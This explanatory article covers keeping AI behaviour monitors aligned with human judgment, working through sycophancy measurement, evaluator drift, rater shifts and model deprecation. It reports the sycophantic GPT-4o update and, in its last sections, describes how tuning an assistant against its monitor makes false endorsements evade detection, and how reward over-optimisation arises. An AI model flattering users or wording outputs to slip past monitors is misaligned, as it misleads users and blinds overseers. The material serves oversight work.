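# Fixed and automatically recalibrated AI evaluators: keeping behaviour monitors faithful to human judgment over time

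## What a behaviour monitor is and what can change around it

A behaviour monitor is an automated evaluator that runs continually on the outputs of a deployed AI system and reports how often, or how severely, some behaviour occurs. The evaluator is usually a language model that scores each output against written criteria (a rubric). Much of the literature calls this evaluator a judge. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a survey from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, uses "monitoring" for any measurement of an AI system after it is at least partly in use.

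Sycophancy, an assistant's habit of agreeing with or flattering its user at the expense of truth or good advice, shows why companies want monitors. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, that made the assistant noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. Most of the tests before release had looked good, and users in a small trial had seemed to like the update. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), no evaluation in its release process tracked sycophancy.

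OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports two measurements of sycophancy. In the offline one, the models answered a fixed set of messages, and the main version of GPT-5 scored 0.052, against 0.145 for GPT-4o. In the online one, which used a random sample of replies to real users, the prevalence of sycophancy was 69% lower among free users and 75% lower among paying users. A behaviour monitor is an online measurement repeated week after week. Because it samples live traffic instead of using a fixed set of messages, the questions can change between measurements, and so can much else.

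A monitor is useful only while its scores match how people would judge the same replies. When agreement declines, the monitor's owners can keep the evaluator fixed until a person decides to change it, or let software update it from new human labels, which are the verdicts or scores people give to individual outputs.

### From a reply to a weekly rate

A hypothetical monitor covers 10,000 conversations a week. It flags replies in which an assistant endorses a user's false claim in order to please the user, such as the claim that antibiotics cure colds.

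For each conversation, the evaluator receives the text, the criteria and perhaps a few examples with their correct scores. It returns a score, which can be a plain yes or no. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) used GPT-4o to mark each reply 1 or 0 on three forms of sycophancy, one at a time, and took the share of 1s as the rate. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) instead used language models to rate whole conversations on eight items from 1 to 5, with a short example for each point of the scale. Turning graded scores into a count requires a threshold, so suppose that the monitor in the example grades from 1 to 5 and flags any conversation that scores 4 or more. The weekly rate is the share of that week's conversations that it flags.

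The owners compare that rate with a baseline, often the rate at launch, and an alarm goes off when the two differ by more than a set margin. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, describes the common arrangement for quality scores, in which a dashboard shows a running average and an on-call team gets a message when the average falls. There is less agreement on how to choose the baseline and the margin. Participants in the workshops that Rao and colleagues drew on named both as gaps.

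At launch, the assistant in the example endorses a false claim in 3.5% of conversations, or 350 a week. The evaluator catches 315 of these and wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,650, which adds about 480. It therefore flags roughly 800 conversations, or 8%, and three in five of those flags are mistakes. When a behaviour is rare, a large share of any evaluator's flags will be mistakes, even if its error rate on ordinary replies is small. Its owners can still use the flagged rate to compare one week with another. If the true rate doubled to 7%, the flagged rate would rise from 8% to about 11%.

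### Checking the evaluator against people

Li estimates that one call to a strong evaluator costs about $0.0016, so scoring 10,000 short conversations costs about $16. Human labelling costs far more, and in the example people label a random sample of 300 conversations a week.

*The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar working system at Netflix. Its evaluators check the short texts that explain why the service recommends a title. During a large trial, the system produced hundreds of thousands of these texts a week, and people labelled about 300. At least three raters saw each of these, and the majority verdict became the human label. The sample was weighted towards new titles, where the team expected problems to appear first.

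With human labels in hand, the owners can work out how well the evaluator matches them. Four measures recur:

- Sensitivity is the share of real cases that the evaluator flags. Of 350 false endorsements it flags 315, so its sensitivity is 0.90.
- Specificity is the share of other replies that it leaves alone. Of 9,650 it passes about 9,170, so its specificity is 0.95.
- Cohen's kappa is agreement beyond what chance would produce: κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ). Here pₒ is the share of cases on which evaluator and people agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree if each kept its own proportion of yes and no but gave the verdicts out at random. In the example pₒ is 0.948 and pₑ is 0.891, so κ is about 0.53.
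- Mean absolute error is for graded scores, and is the average distance between the evaluator's score and the human one. If people give three replies 4, 2 and 5 and the evaluator gives them 3, 2 and 3, the error is (1 + 0 + 2) / 3 = 1.

Kappa is included because raw agreement can be very misleading when a behaviour is rare. An evaluator that never flagged anything would agree with people on 96.5% of the conversations in the example, more than the real evaluator's 94.8%, but its kappa would be zero. The names of the measures can also confuse readers. Kong and colleagues call the share of bad texts that their evaluator rejects "specificity", because they treat a pass as the positive result. In a monitor that looks for bad replies, the same quantity is sensitivity.

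People do not agree perfectly with each other, so an evaluator's agreement with them should be judged against their own. The evaluator in *DART* (2026), which had to spot cases of what the paper calls harm drift, reached a kappa of 0.66 against human annotators on 200 samples, with 82.5% raw agreement and 80.4% sensitivity. The two annotators reached a kappa of 0.72 with each other. Disagreement does not always mean the evaluator is wrong. OpenAI found only 75% agreement between people and a model that checked factual claims, but when staff looked into the disagreements, they found that the model had tended to identify more of the errors correctly.

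A weekly sample of 300 is also small for estimating sensitivity. At a true rate of 3.5%, it contains ten or eleven real cases, so one extra miss changes that week's estimate by about ten percentage points.

### The range from fixed to recalibrated

A fixed evaluator is one whose model, criteria, examples, threshold and alarm baseline change only when a person decides to change them. The baseline is included because moving it changes what the monitor reports even when every score stays the same. Recalibration means automatically updating any of these parts from new human labels. Statisticians use the word more narrowly, for making stated probabilities match observed frequencies. Few monitors are entirely fixed or entirely recalibrated, because their owners can treat each part differently.

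| Part | Frozen | Edited by hand | Updated automatically |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | One dated version stays in use | Staff adopt a newer version after comparing the two | Software retrains the model on recent labels |
| Criteria | The wording at launch | An editor adds a rule about half-hearted endorsements | A second language model rewrites the wording to fit recent labels |
| Examples | The same worked examples every week | A reviewer replaces a confusing one | Software searches for the set that best reproduces recent labels |
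| Threshold | Flag at 4 or above | The team lowers it to 3 after a review | Software picks the cut-off that best matches recent labels |
| Alarm baseline | The launch rate of 8% | The team resets it after a new release | A rolling average of recent weeks |

*Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* uses a nearly fixed evaluator. It applies criteria written by earlier researchers, using a version of GPT-4o dated November 2024 with the temperature set to zero, which removes most of the randomness from the model's output. The dated version matters because many owners reach their evaluator through a provider's API. If the provider changes the model but keeps its name, the evaluator changes without its owners knowing.

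*PromptOps* (Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues, 2026) describes a system near the other end. Its software decides when to update, rewrites the criteria or selects new examples, and deploys the result without human approval. Netflix's system falls in between. When agreement drops too far, an automatic process tunes new criteria on the enlarged set of labels, but a person must approve them before they go live, and the old criteria remain available in case the new ones are worse. This process had not yet run in live use when Kong and colleagues wrote, because the evaluator had stayed within bounds in every week of the trial.

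Those bounds can also change. The Netflix team scores each human rater against the majority label, as it does the evaluator, and requires the evaluator's score to be no more than two standard deviations below the raters' average. Suppose three raters match the majority on 96%, 94% and 92% of texts. The average is 94%, the standard deviation is 2 points, and the floor is 90%. In a week of harder texts, the raters might score 94%, 88% and 82%, and the floor would drop to 76%. This is reasonable, because the evaluator should not trigger an alarm over texts that people also find hard. But it also makes the alarm less likely to go off in a week when the raters themselves become unsure.

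### Four things that can move

After launch, the incoming cases can change, and so can the system's behaviour, the evaluator and the human standard.

The mix of cases affects the overall rate a monitor reports. In Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), an automated classifier found sycophancy in 9% of the conversations in which people asked Claude for personal advice, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Relationships made up 12% of the conversations. If that share doubled while Claude's behaviour on each topic stayed the same, the overall rate would rise from 9% to about 11%.

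A behaviour change is a change in what the monitored system does with the same kind of case, as with the GPT-4o update. An evaluator change is a change in how the evaluator scores the same output. When Li rescored the same items with a different version of Google's Gemini model, most of the average scores rose, by up to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. A standard change is a change in how people judge the same output. It can happen gradually, as raters get used to something, or deliberately. At Netflix, when the weekly review repeatedly finds a problem that the raters' guidelines do not cover, experts revise the guidelines and then retune the evaluator to match. Agreement can stay high through such a revision while the rate of rejected texts rises sharply.

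Now suppose that agreement in the running example falls from 94.8% to 91.8%. In a sample of 300 that is nine more disagreements than usual, which could just about be bad luck, but assume that it persists for several weeks. Any of the four could be responsible:

| What moved | Share flagged | Share that people label as false endorsement | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (launch) | 8% | 3.5% | 94.8% |
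| Cases: more users bring up topics on which the assistant has always endorsed false claims in soft wording | 8% | 6.5% | 91.8% |
| Behaviour: the assistant starts to endorse false claims in soft wording | 8% | 6.5% | 91.8% |
| Standard: raters begin to count soft endorsements that they used to let pass | 8% | 6.5% | 91.8% |
| Evaluator: an unannounced update makes it stricter | 11% | 3.5% | 91.8% |

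A change in the cases, the behaviour or the standard gives the same result in every column, because in each, 300 conversations a week have become ones that people object to but the evaluator passes. The stricter evaluator looks different because flags have risen without a rise in human labels. But a warmer tone from the assistant, with no increase in false endorsements, could also produce those numbers if the evaluator misclassified warmth as agreement. Anyone who watches only the flagged share will mistake 11% for the doubling of the true rate worked out above.

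Agreement can also stay almost the same when the assistant's behaviour changes. If the assistant endorses twice as many false claims in the same wording as before, the evaluator still catches nine in ten of them, and agreement falls by only about two tenths of a point. The level of agreement is therefore a poor guide to whether the behaviour has changed, and a fall in agreement on new cases does not identify the cause. To separate the causes, the owners need something fixed, such as a frozen set of labelled outputs for the current evaluator to score again.

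The term "judge drift" can obscure what has changed, because researchers define it differently. Kleinkop and colleagues use it for a loss of agreement between a fixed evaluator and the verdicts that people intend, whose causes include changes in users, policies and cases. Li uses it for a change in the evaluator itself, and adds that this interpretation is weaker if the human standard also changes.

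When the weekly labels begin to diverge from the evaluator's scores, the owners can hold the evaluator fixed or recalibrate it. The best reason to hold it fixed is that a weekly rate can show a change in behaviour only if the same reply would get the same score in any week. An evaluator that is recalibrated to recent labels may shift along with the behaviour and report less change than took place, which is known as absorption. The best reason to recalibrate is that a constant evaluator is of little use once its scores no longer match what people mean by the behaviour. A fixed monitor can stay at 8% while people find nearly twice as many false endorsements as at launch, even though the owners already have the labels that would correct it. Each reason applies to some rows of the table. If the assistant has slipped into softer wording, new criteria fitted to the labels would bring the monitor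 back into line with people, but if the raters have changed their minds, the same criteria would raise the reported rate even though the assistant had not changed.

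## Human labels as a reference that also changes

Whether a monitor should follow its raters when they change their minds depends on which standard it is meant to reflect. That standard could be the judgment of the original raters, the current raters or the assistant's users, or it could be a written policy.

Raters at launch and current raters can judge the same reply differently. Suppose a user writes that he will take leftover antibiotics for his cold because they worked last time. The assistant answers that it makes sense to stick with what has worked and that rest and fluids will help too, but it never states that antibiotics cure colds. The launch raters let replies like this pass, while the current raters count them as endorsements of a false claim. The user is probably pleased with the reply. The policy prohibits endorsing false claims but doesn't settle whether this reply does so.

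Keeping the first annotators as the reference makes each week's results comparable with those at launch, but it also preserves whatever they missed. Current annotators know the current cases, but their standard may have shifted without anyone noticing. The assistant should serve its users, but their approval is a poor standard for a sycophancy monitor, since the users in OpenAI's small trial seemed to like the sycophantic GPT-4o update. Anyone can read and dispute a written policy, and it changes on a known date.

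Spurthi Tallam, a software engineer writing in the Hindustan Times, gives the example of a chatbot that correctly explains who qualifies for a government scheme but leaves out the application deadline. One reviewer passes the answer because the rules are accurate, while another fails it because a citizen who relied on it would miss the deadline. Tallam argues that someone in authority has to decide what the system is for before anyone calculates pass rates. High agreement among reviewers does not settle the question, because reviewers who share a misunderstanding will also agree.

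This makes a written policy the best reference, with human labels as evidence of how people apply it. But people seem unable to write a complete one in advance.

### Criteria that change during grading

Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, watched nine developers who had deployed language models try to build evaluators. The researchers' task required GPT-3.5 Turbo to pick out up to three well-known entities from each of 100 tweets and describe each in a sentence, without extracting hashtags. The developers used EvalGen, a tool in which GPT-4 suggests criteria that the user can edit. The user then marks outputs as good or bad while the tool generates several candidate checks for each criterion, some in Python and some as prompts for a language model. EvalGen keeps the checks that best match the user's grades. Each developer had up to 40 minutes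 and thought aloud.

The participants needed criteria to grade outputs, but they changed those criteria as they graded, which Shankar and colleagues call criteria drift. Five of the nine wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. For instance, two participants had a rule that entities must be proper nouns, and at first they failed any output with a single exception. After seeing how much the outputs varied, both wanted to require only that most entities be proper nouns.

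The ban on hashtags was ambiguous. If a tweet contained "#Nike", one participant did not want Nike in the output at all, while another wanted it there without the symbol. A third began to wonder about the rule only after seeing outputs of both kinds, and said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." Another participant twice gave a bad grade to an output they did not think was bad, to stay consistent with their earlier grades, so those labels no longer recorded what the participant thought.

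The study is evidence against settling criteria in advance, because people notice some of the distinctions they care about only when they see an output that raises them. More careful drafting would help, but drafters can only cover the cases they imagine. Shankar and colleagues point out that changing the prompt or the model can produce new kinds of output, so the criteria may need revising again. The proper-noun rule is worrying for monitoring because the participants loosened it to fit what the model was already doing.

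The study had nine participants working mostly on one task, so it can show that criteria drift happens, but not how common it is, how many verdicts it changes, or whether the criteria would eventually have settled. Shankar and colleagues doubt that they would have, because the criteria depended on the outputs, and they compare the situation to a court of law, where new cases keep testing the standard. Their argument is reasonable, but they did not observe continued drift, because the participants had little time to iterate and the study did not cover deployment. The participants also wrote their own criteria, and raters who work from someone else's guidelines might drift less.

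*MetricMate* (Gebreegziabher, Chiang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern among six people who wrote criteria for a hospital intake chatbot while reading 50 of its exchanges with patients. Participants added criteria when their original list did not cover what they were reading. They also disagreed with each other. One wanted the chatbot to skip sympathetic small talk, while two others counted it in the chatbot's favour.

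### Changes of rater and majority votes

When raters disagree about the same small talk, labels can change simply because one of them leaves the team. Suppose that three raters label each conversation in the running example by majority vote. Two of them accept soft endorsements and the third objects, so these replies pass by two votes to one. Then one of the lenient raters leaves, and the replacement objects to soft endorsements. The same replies now fail by two votes to one. If 3% of conversations contain such replies, the human rate rises from 3.5% to 6.5%, although nobody has changed their mind and the assistant behaves as before. Owners who kept the individual votes, and not just the majority label, could see that one vote in three had changed and whose it was.

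Researchers at Google Research and the Rochester Institute of Technology studied how many raters each example needs. According to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks systematically ignore how humans disagree, Google study finds*, they built a simulator from five real datasets on toxicity, chatbot safety and offensiveness across cultures. They used it to generate ratings for two models, one worse by a controlled amount, and tried thousands of ways to divide a labelling budget to see which reliably detected the difference. The usual three to five raters per example were often too few. Reliable results that also captured the range of opinion generally required more than ten raters per example.

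About 1,000 labels in total could be enough, but only with the right split between examples and raters. The best split was many examples with a few raters each for comparing a model with the majority verdict, and fewer examples with many more raters each for measuring how opinion divides.

A monitor's owners need to know both. With three raters per conversation, 300 conversations a week produce 900 labels. With twelve raters per conversation, the same 900 labels would cover only 75 conversations, including two or three real false endorsements, far too few to estimate sensitivity. A sensible compromise would be to keep the 300-conversation sample for the weekly rate and occasionally send a few borderline replies to a large panel. The Google study offers only indirect support for this, since it was about telling two models apart rather than following one for months.

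### Labels made with the model's answer in view

Human labelling is expensive, so an evaluator's owners may be tempted to show raters its verdict and ask them to confirm or correct it. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested how this affects the labels. They mainly used 200 excerpts from group conversations in New York about vaccine decisions and community needs during the pandemic. Five crowdworkers labelled each excerpt, choosing from 20 labels such as "not wanting to get the virus", and a label counted if at least three of them applied it.

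One group of annotators worked alone. Other groups saw labels suggested by GPT-4, either as plain text, as text that disclosed their AI origin, or as highlighted options. The researchers repeated parts of the experiment with a Llama model and with conversations from Boston, for a total of 410 annotators and more than 7,000 annotations.

| Measure | Working alone | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
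| Share of GPT-4's labels that the majority also applied | 40% | 81–87%, depending on the format |
| Share of GPT-4's labels that all five people applied | 8% | 38% with highlighted options |
| GPT-4's average F1 score against the human labels | 0.47 | 0.79 with plain text |
| Excerpts labelled "basing decisions on data" | 4 | 19 with plain text |
| Average time per excerpt | 54 seconds | 66–79 seconds |

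The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of the model's labels that are correct with the share of correct labels it finds. GPT-4's labels were the same in both columns, so its score rose only because the human labels changed. The suggestions did not save time, although the assisted groups had an extra question to answer about each excerpt. Assisted annotators reported more confidence in their answers. They did not fail basic comprehension checks significantly more often, which suggests they were still reading the excerpts.

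In the running example, suppose raters see the evaluator's verdict first and adopt it in half of the cases where they would otherwise have disagreed. Agreement would rise from 94.8% to 97.4%, and kappa from 0.53 to 0.80, even though the evaluator had not changed. The human rate of false endorsements would also rise, from 3.5% to 5.7%, because the raters would accept about 240 of the evaluator's mistaken flags.

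The suggestions may have been good ones that reminded people of labels they had overlooked. This is plausible with 20 labels to choose from, but less so with a monitor's single yes-or-no question, so the effect could be smaller there. Inexperience cannot be the whole explanation, because in *The LLM Effect* (2024), expert annotators' agreement with a model rose from 43.9% to 71.5% when they saw its suggestions.

 

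Some evidence points the other way. In *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021), student annotators corrected many wrong suggestions and seemed less prone to accept the model's errors. Some of those errors may have been easy to spot, since the model sometimes suggested an opinion label for posts unrelated to the topic. A fluent modern evaluator makes fewer such mistakes. Owners can easily keep the evaluator's verdict from influencing raters by hiding it until each rater has answered.

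### A category that widens as clear cases grow rare

Even a stable team that works without suggestions can change how it labels. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed 21 students 1,000 dots, one at a time, in colours from purple to blue, and asked whether each dot was blue. For some students, the share of dots from the blue half of the range fell from 50% to 6%, and they began to call dots blue that they had earlier said were not blue. Students who saw a steady mix did not shift.

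The effect persisted when the researchers warned participants that blue dots would become rarer, and when they told participants to be consistent and offered $10 to the five who were most consistent. It also appeared in moral judgments. In one experiment, 84 students acted as an ethics board and judged 240 research proposals. As the share of clearly unethical proposals fell from a third to about 4%, the students became more likely to reject ambiguous ones.

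When blue dots became more common, the effect reversed, and participants called fewer of the ambiguous dots blue. This reversal may be the greater danger for a monitor, because if false endorsements became common, raters might stop flagging borderline ones, and their labels would understate the increase.

Later research suggests that the effect depends on whether people get feedback. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, had 51 people do the dot task online, both with and without feedback after each answer. As blue dots became rare, the category widened without feedback and narrowed with it. Lyu and colleagues suggest that people without feedback notice how seldom they answer yes and start saying yes more often, while people with feedback notice their false alarms and become more cautious. *How one block of trials influences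 the next*, a large online study of skin-lesion images, also found narrowing with feedback, but only a weak widening without it, which was not statistically clear.

*Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* (Albrecht and Spektor, 2025) cites work in which the effect appeared in judgments of women's body size but not men's, and a finding that the effect shrinks or disappears if the rare category comes to include more extreme examples. In March 2026, Lukas Roeseler wrote in a comment on the website of FORRT, a group that promotes reproducible research, that he had reproduced the first dot experiment's results from the original data. He added that a student of his had failed to replicate them with new participants online. Lyu's participants were also online, so the online setting alone does not explain the failure.

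Raters for a monitor usually get no feedback on individual labels, and the category tends to widen under that condition. The experiments involved much larger changes in prevalence than a rise from 3.5% to 7%, but owners could still cause a large change by accident. In the running example, raters who review only flagged conversations find a real false endorsement in about two out of five. If the owners then move them to a random sample, the share falls to about one in 29, much like the fall in the dot experiment. Regularly adding clear cases to each batch might keep the raters' category from shifting, if the owners exclude those cases from the weekly rate.

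### Testing an evaluator against human disagreement

A fixed pass mark such as 90% agreement makes little sense if people disagree with each other and their verdicts can change. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes comparing the evaluator with individual people instead. The test needs at least three human annotators and 50 to 100 examples they have labelled, and it gives a yes-or-no answer on whether the evaluator can replace a human annotator.

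A related measure is the probability that the evaluator's label is at least as good as that of a randomly chosen annotator, where "better" can mean closer to what the other people said. With a panel of three, this means comparing the evaluator with each rater in turn by counting how many of the other two raters each one matches. If all three raters flag a reply and the evaluator passes it, the evaluator loses every comparison. If two flag the reply and one passes it, an evaluator that passes it ties with all three. The measure therefore penalises an evaluator for departing from a unanimous panel, but not for taking the minority side when people are split. Comparing the evaluator with the majority label would count both as the same mistake.

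Calderon and colleagues tried six language models and four prompting techniques on ten datasets. On nine of the ten, at least one combination of model and technique passed. This shows that an evaluator can often match a human annotator, but because they tried so many combinations, we can't infer much about whether any particular evaluator will.

A rare behaviour makes the test harder to use, just as it makes raw agreement misleading, because a random sample of 100 conversations in the running example would contain only three or four false endorsements. Calderon and colleagues propose a modified version for unbalanced labels. The test also depends on who is on the panel at the time. If all the panel members have come to object to soft endorsements, an evaluator that follows them will pass, much as the floor in Netflix's system moves with its raters. Passing shows that the evaluator is consistent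 with the current panel, but not whether the panel's standard has moved for a good reason.

### Telling a revision from slippage

People sometimes revise a standard because they have learned something, such as that a certain kind of reply misleads users. A standard can also slip, which means it changes because of what people have recently been reading or who is on the team, rather than for a reason they could defend. Revision and slippage look the same in the weekly labels, but owners can test which one has occurred.

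They can begin by asking for a reason for the change, which should concern the reply and its effect on the user, not how it compares with other recent replies. The EvalGen participants who asked whether "Nike" was acceptable without its hashtag had found a gap in their rule. Those who relaxed the proper-noun rule after seeing the model's outputs would need to explain why an output with a few common nouns is good enough for its users, because otherwise they have only lowered the standard to match what the model produces.

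Next, the owners can apply the new standard to old cases. If a reply is wrong now, it was also wrong at launch, so the launch rate needs correcting too. Finally, they can explain the reason for the new standard to people who have not seen recent outputs. These people don't need to share the current raters' first reaction, since experience may have taught the raters something, but they should find the reason convincing once they hear it.

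The reply about leftover antibiotics is a hard case for these tests. Suppose the current raters explain that the reply will leave the user more confident in a false belief that the assistant never stated. This is a good reason, and the owners can turn it into a rule to flag any reply that a reasonable reader would take as agreement with the false claim.

If only the standard has changed, a launch sample of 300 conversations should contain about nine soft endorsements. Suppose raters who cannot see the conversations' dates flag eight soft endorsements under the new rule. They are applying the rule evenly, and the sample's launch rate rises from 3.5% to about 6.2%. But slippage could produce the same result, because raters whose idea of a false endorsement has widened will also see more of them in old conversations.

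The owners recruit 24 people who have not seen recent outputs. Twelve judge the antibiotics reply under the launch criteria, and two flag it. The other twelve receive the new rule and the reason for it, and seven flag it. The rule evidently affects how people outside the team judge the reply, which counts in favour of a revision. But the current raters all flag this reply, while the newcomers who received the rule are almost evenly split. Some of the newcomers think the assistant was only being polite and its advice about rest was sound.

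The current raters may know something that the newcomers do not. If they have seen users take the antibiotics after such replies, they can add that to the reason and put the case to a new panel. If people remain split, more labels will not settle the question, because the disagreement is about how much the assistant should risk annoying a user to correct him. Tallam argues that an institution should decide such conflicts of priority rather than leave them to a majority vote among annotators. Until the owners decide, they should keep labels on such replies out of any automatic update.

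## How an evaluator with fixed criteria loses agreement with people

An evaluator can show whether a behaviour is becoming more common without being very accurate, as long as its error rates stay constant. In the running example, it flags 90% of real false endorsements and 5% of everything else. If the true rate is p, the share it flags is 0.90p + 0.05(1 − p), or 0.05 + 0.85p. When the owners subtract one week's flagged share from another's, the 0.05 cancels out, and the difference is 85% of the change in the true rate.

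This only works while the error rates stay constant, because a stricter evaluator can make the assistant seem to have got worse. If software updates the evaluator every week, any update could change the error rates. When only people can change the evaluator, each change has a date and a person's name, and the owners can ask that person what they changed and why.

Fixing the evaluator also protects it from raters whose standard has slipped. A fixed evaluator can last for some time. Netflix's stayed within its bounds in every week of a large trial. But the owners of a fixed evaluator control only some of what determines its agreement with people.

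### Cases that the criteria did not anticipate

Suppose the launch criteria require the evaluator to flag any reply that tells the user a false claim is true. Months later, the company adds a feature that writes emails for users. A user asks for an email to his doctor requesting antibiotics and saying that they will clear up his cold in two days. The assistant writes a persuasive email and never mentions that antibiotics don't work on colds. The evaluator passes the conversation because the assistant never directly told the user that the claim was true, but the raters count it as a false endorsement because the assistant helped him act on a false belief.

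If 150 conversations a week go this way, the human rate rises from 3.5% to 5%, while the flagged rate stays at about 8%. The evaluator now catches 315 of 500 real cases instead of 315 of 350, so its sensitivity drops from 0.90 to 0.63. Raw agreement falls only from 94.8% to 93.4%. The weekly sample of 300 contains four or five of these emails, so the owners may need several weeks to notice a pattern, and they will notice it only if someone reads the disagreements instead of just counting them. Better drafting of the criteria at launch would not have helped much, because the feature did not exist then.

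An evaluator can also do worse on replies that its criteria do cover, because the replies come from a newer model. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained evaluators to pick the correct answer to a question from a pair. One of their two question sets contained olympiad-style maths problems with known solutions. The answers came from four older or weaker models, which solved 17–26% of the problems, and five newer or stronger ones, which solved 42–50%.

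The researchers trained three models as evaluators, each with three training methods. On the maths problems, all nine evaluators were less accurate on the stronger models' answers if they had trained only on the weaker models' answers. Training on the stronger models' answers instead improved all nine evaluators' accuracy on those answers, by up to 7.6 percentage points, with little or no loss of accuracy on the weaker models' answers.

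The evaluators seem to have partly learned the habits of particular models. Eight of the nine evaluators trained on the strong models' answers did better on those than on the weak models' answers. This counts against the explanation that a strong model's wrong answers are more convincing and so harder for any evaluator to judge. Nearly all the evaluators also did worse on questions that were not in their training data.

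I would not expect the same numbers in a behaviour monitor.

 

These answers were judged against known solutions rather than human opinion, and a general-purpose model that reads written criteria has not trained on one narrow set of replies. Still, owners who change the model behind their assistant should check the evaluator against human judgments again, even if the criteria stay the same.

### How long a pinned model lasts

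To keep the evaluator's own model from changing, owners can pin it, which means requesting one exact version from the provider. Google's cloud documentation distinguishes an alias such as "gemini-2.0-flash", which always points to the latest stable version, from a fixed version such as "gemini-2.0-flash-001". But providers withdraw fixed versions too, as these dates from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google show:

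| Model version | Version or release date | Withdrawal date | Lifetime | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | August 13, 2026 | October 8, 2026 | 8 weeks | None in earlier release notes |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 5, 2025 | August 5, 2026 | 12 months | 2 months |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 29, 2025 | November 30, 2026 | 14 months | 2 months |
| GPT-5 | August 7, 2025 | December 11, 2026 | 16 months | 6 months |
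| Claude Haiku 3 | March 7, 2024 | April 20, 2026 | 25 months | 2 months |
| GPT-4o, November 2024 version | November 20, 2024 | January 14, 2027 | 26 months | 3 months |

Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model, and acknowledges that researchers then lose access to models they need for ongoing and comparative studies. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, unless safety or compliance requires a faster timeline, although it gave only three months for GPT-4o. The November 2024 version of GPT-4o scored replies in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, and nobody will be able to repeat that measurement through OpenAI's standard API after January 14, 2027. Some developers can arrange dedicated capacity after a shutdown through OpenAI's sales team.

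The effect of a model's withdrawal on a monitor also depends on how the provider handles requests for the old model. Requests for a retired Claude model fail with an error, which stops the monitor but is hard to miss. When Google withdrew Gemini 3.7 Flash, it automatically redirected requests to Gemini 3.8 Flash. A monitor pinned to the old version would have kept producing scores, but from a different model, and its owners could easily have missed the change unless they read the release notes. Li's comparison of Gemini versions suggests that such a switch can shift average scores.

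Google does not always retire models this quickly. *Gemini deprecations* had listed October 16, 2026 as the earliest shutdown date for the main Gemini 2.5 models, but in September Google said it would keep serving them to existing users until further notice. Anyone who pinned one of these models can keep using it for now, but could not have planned on the extension.

Providers also withdraw the settings and tools around a model. Owners could set the temperature to zero to make scores more repeatable, but Anthropic removed that setting from the version of its API dated October 21, 2026, and Google deprecated its temperature setting in July. OpenAI scheduled its hosted evaluation tools and stored prompts to close on November 30, 2026, so owners who kept their criteria there had to move them.

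Owners can avoid most of this with an open-weight model, because anyone can download its parameters and no provider can retire a downloaded copy. In *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, Commey (2026) ran two such models, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, on a Mac mini with 16 GB of memory. Commey fixed the model version, its compression, the operating system, the type of hardware and the temperature, but warns that the software that runs the model and the state of the hardware can still affect its outputs. Owners can also freeze that software until a security problem or a broken machine forces an update.

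An open-weight model may be a weaker evaluator. Commey's models had only 7 or 8 billion parameters, and models that small might miss borderline endorsements that a larger hosted model would catch. For a monitor that has to run for years, an open-weight model seems the better choice if it agrees with people about as well as a hosted one at launch. If it doesn't, the monitor's owners should expect to replace a hosted model every year or two, and should use the notice period before each retirement to score the same conversations with both the old and new models.

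### Tuning the assistant against its own monitor

Even a stable evaluator becomes less reliable if the company uses its scores to improve the assistant. If staff keep trying new instructions for the assistant and adopt whichever ones lower the flagged rate, some of those instructions will reduce false endorsements, but others will only make false endorsements harder for the evaluator to recognise.

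After a few months, half of the assistant's false endorsements are worded softly enough that the evaluator passes them. Mistaken flags have also halved, because the assistant has dropped some of the warm phrases that used to trigger them. People still find false endorsements in 3.5% of conversations, but the flagged rate has fallen from 8% to 4%, which makes the assistant look much improved. The evaluator's sensitivity has halved to 0.45 and kappa has fallen from 0.53 to 0.40, even though raw agreement has risen from 94.8% to 95.7% because there are fewer mistaken flags.

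Researchers first studied this problem in reward models, which are trained to predict which answers people prefer. Developers use a reward model's scores to train an assistant because they cannot ask people about every answer. In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton studied what happens when training pushes hard against a fixed reward model. They used a much larger "gold" model in place of human raters to measure true quality cheaply. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes how the reward model's scores almost always keep rising, while true quality rises for a while and then often falls. Researchers call this over-optimisation. Larger reward models and more training data reduce it.

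One remedy is to keep retraining the reward model on fresh labels. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested how well this works over four rounds. In each round, the current assistant produced pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, and a gold model with 7 billion parameters labelled the better answer in each pair. The researchers trained a small reward model on those labels, then trained the assistant against it.

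In the first round, the true quality of the most heavily tuned assistants collapsed, but after repeated retraining of the reward model it held up under the same amount of tuning. The best results came from training the reward model on the labels from every round and restarting the assistant from its original version each time. Gains shrank after the third round, and every variant still showed some over-optimisation after the fourth. When training continued from the previous round's assistant instead of restarting, the assistant over-optimised again in the second round and did not recover, despite the retrained reward model.

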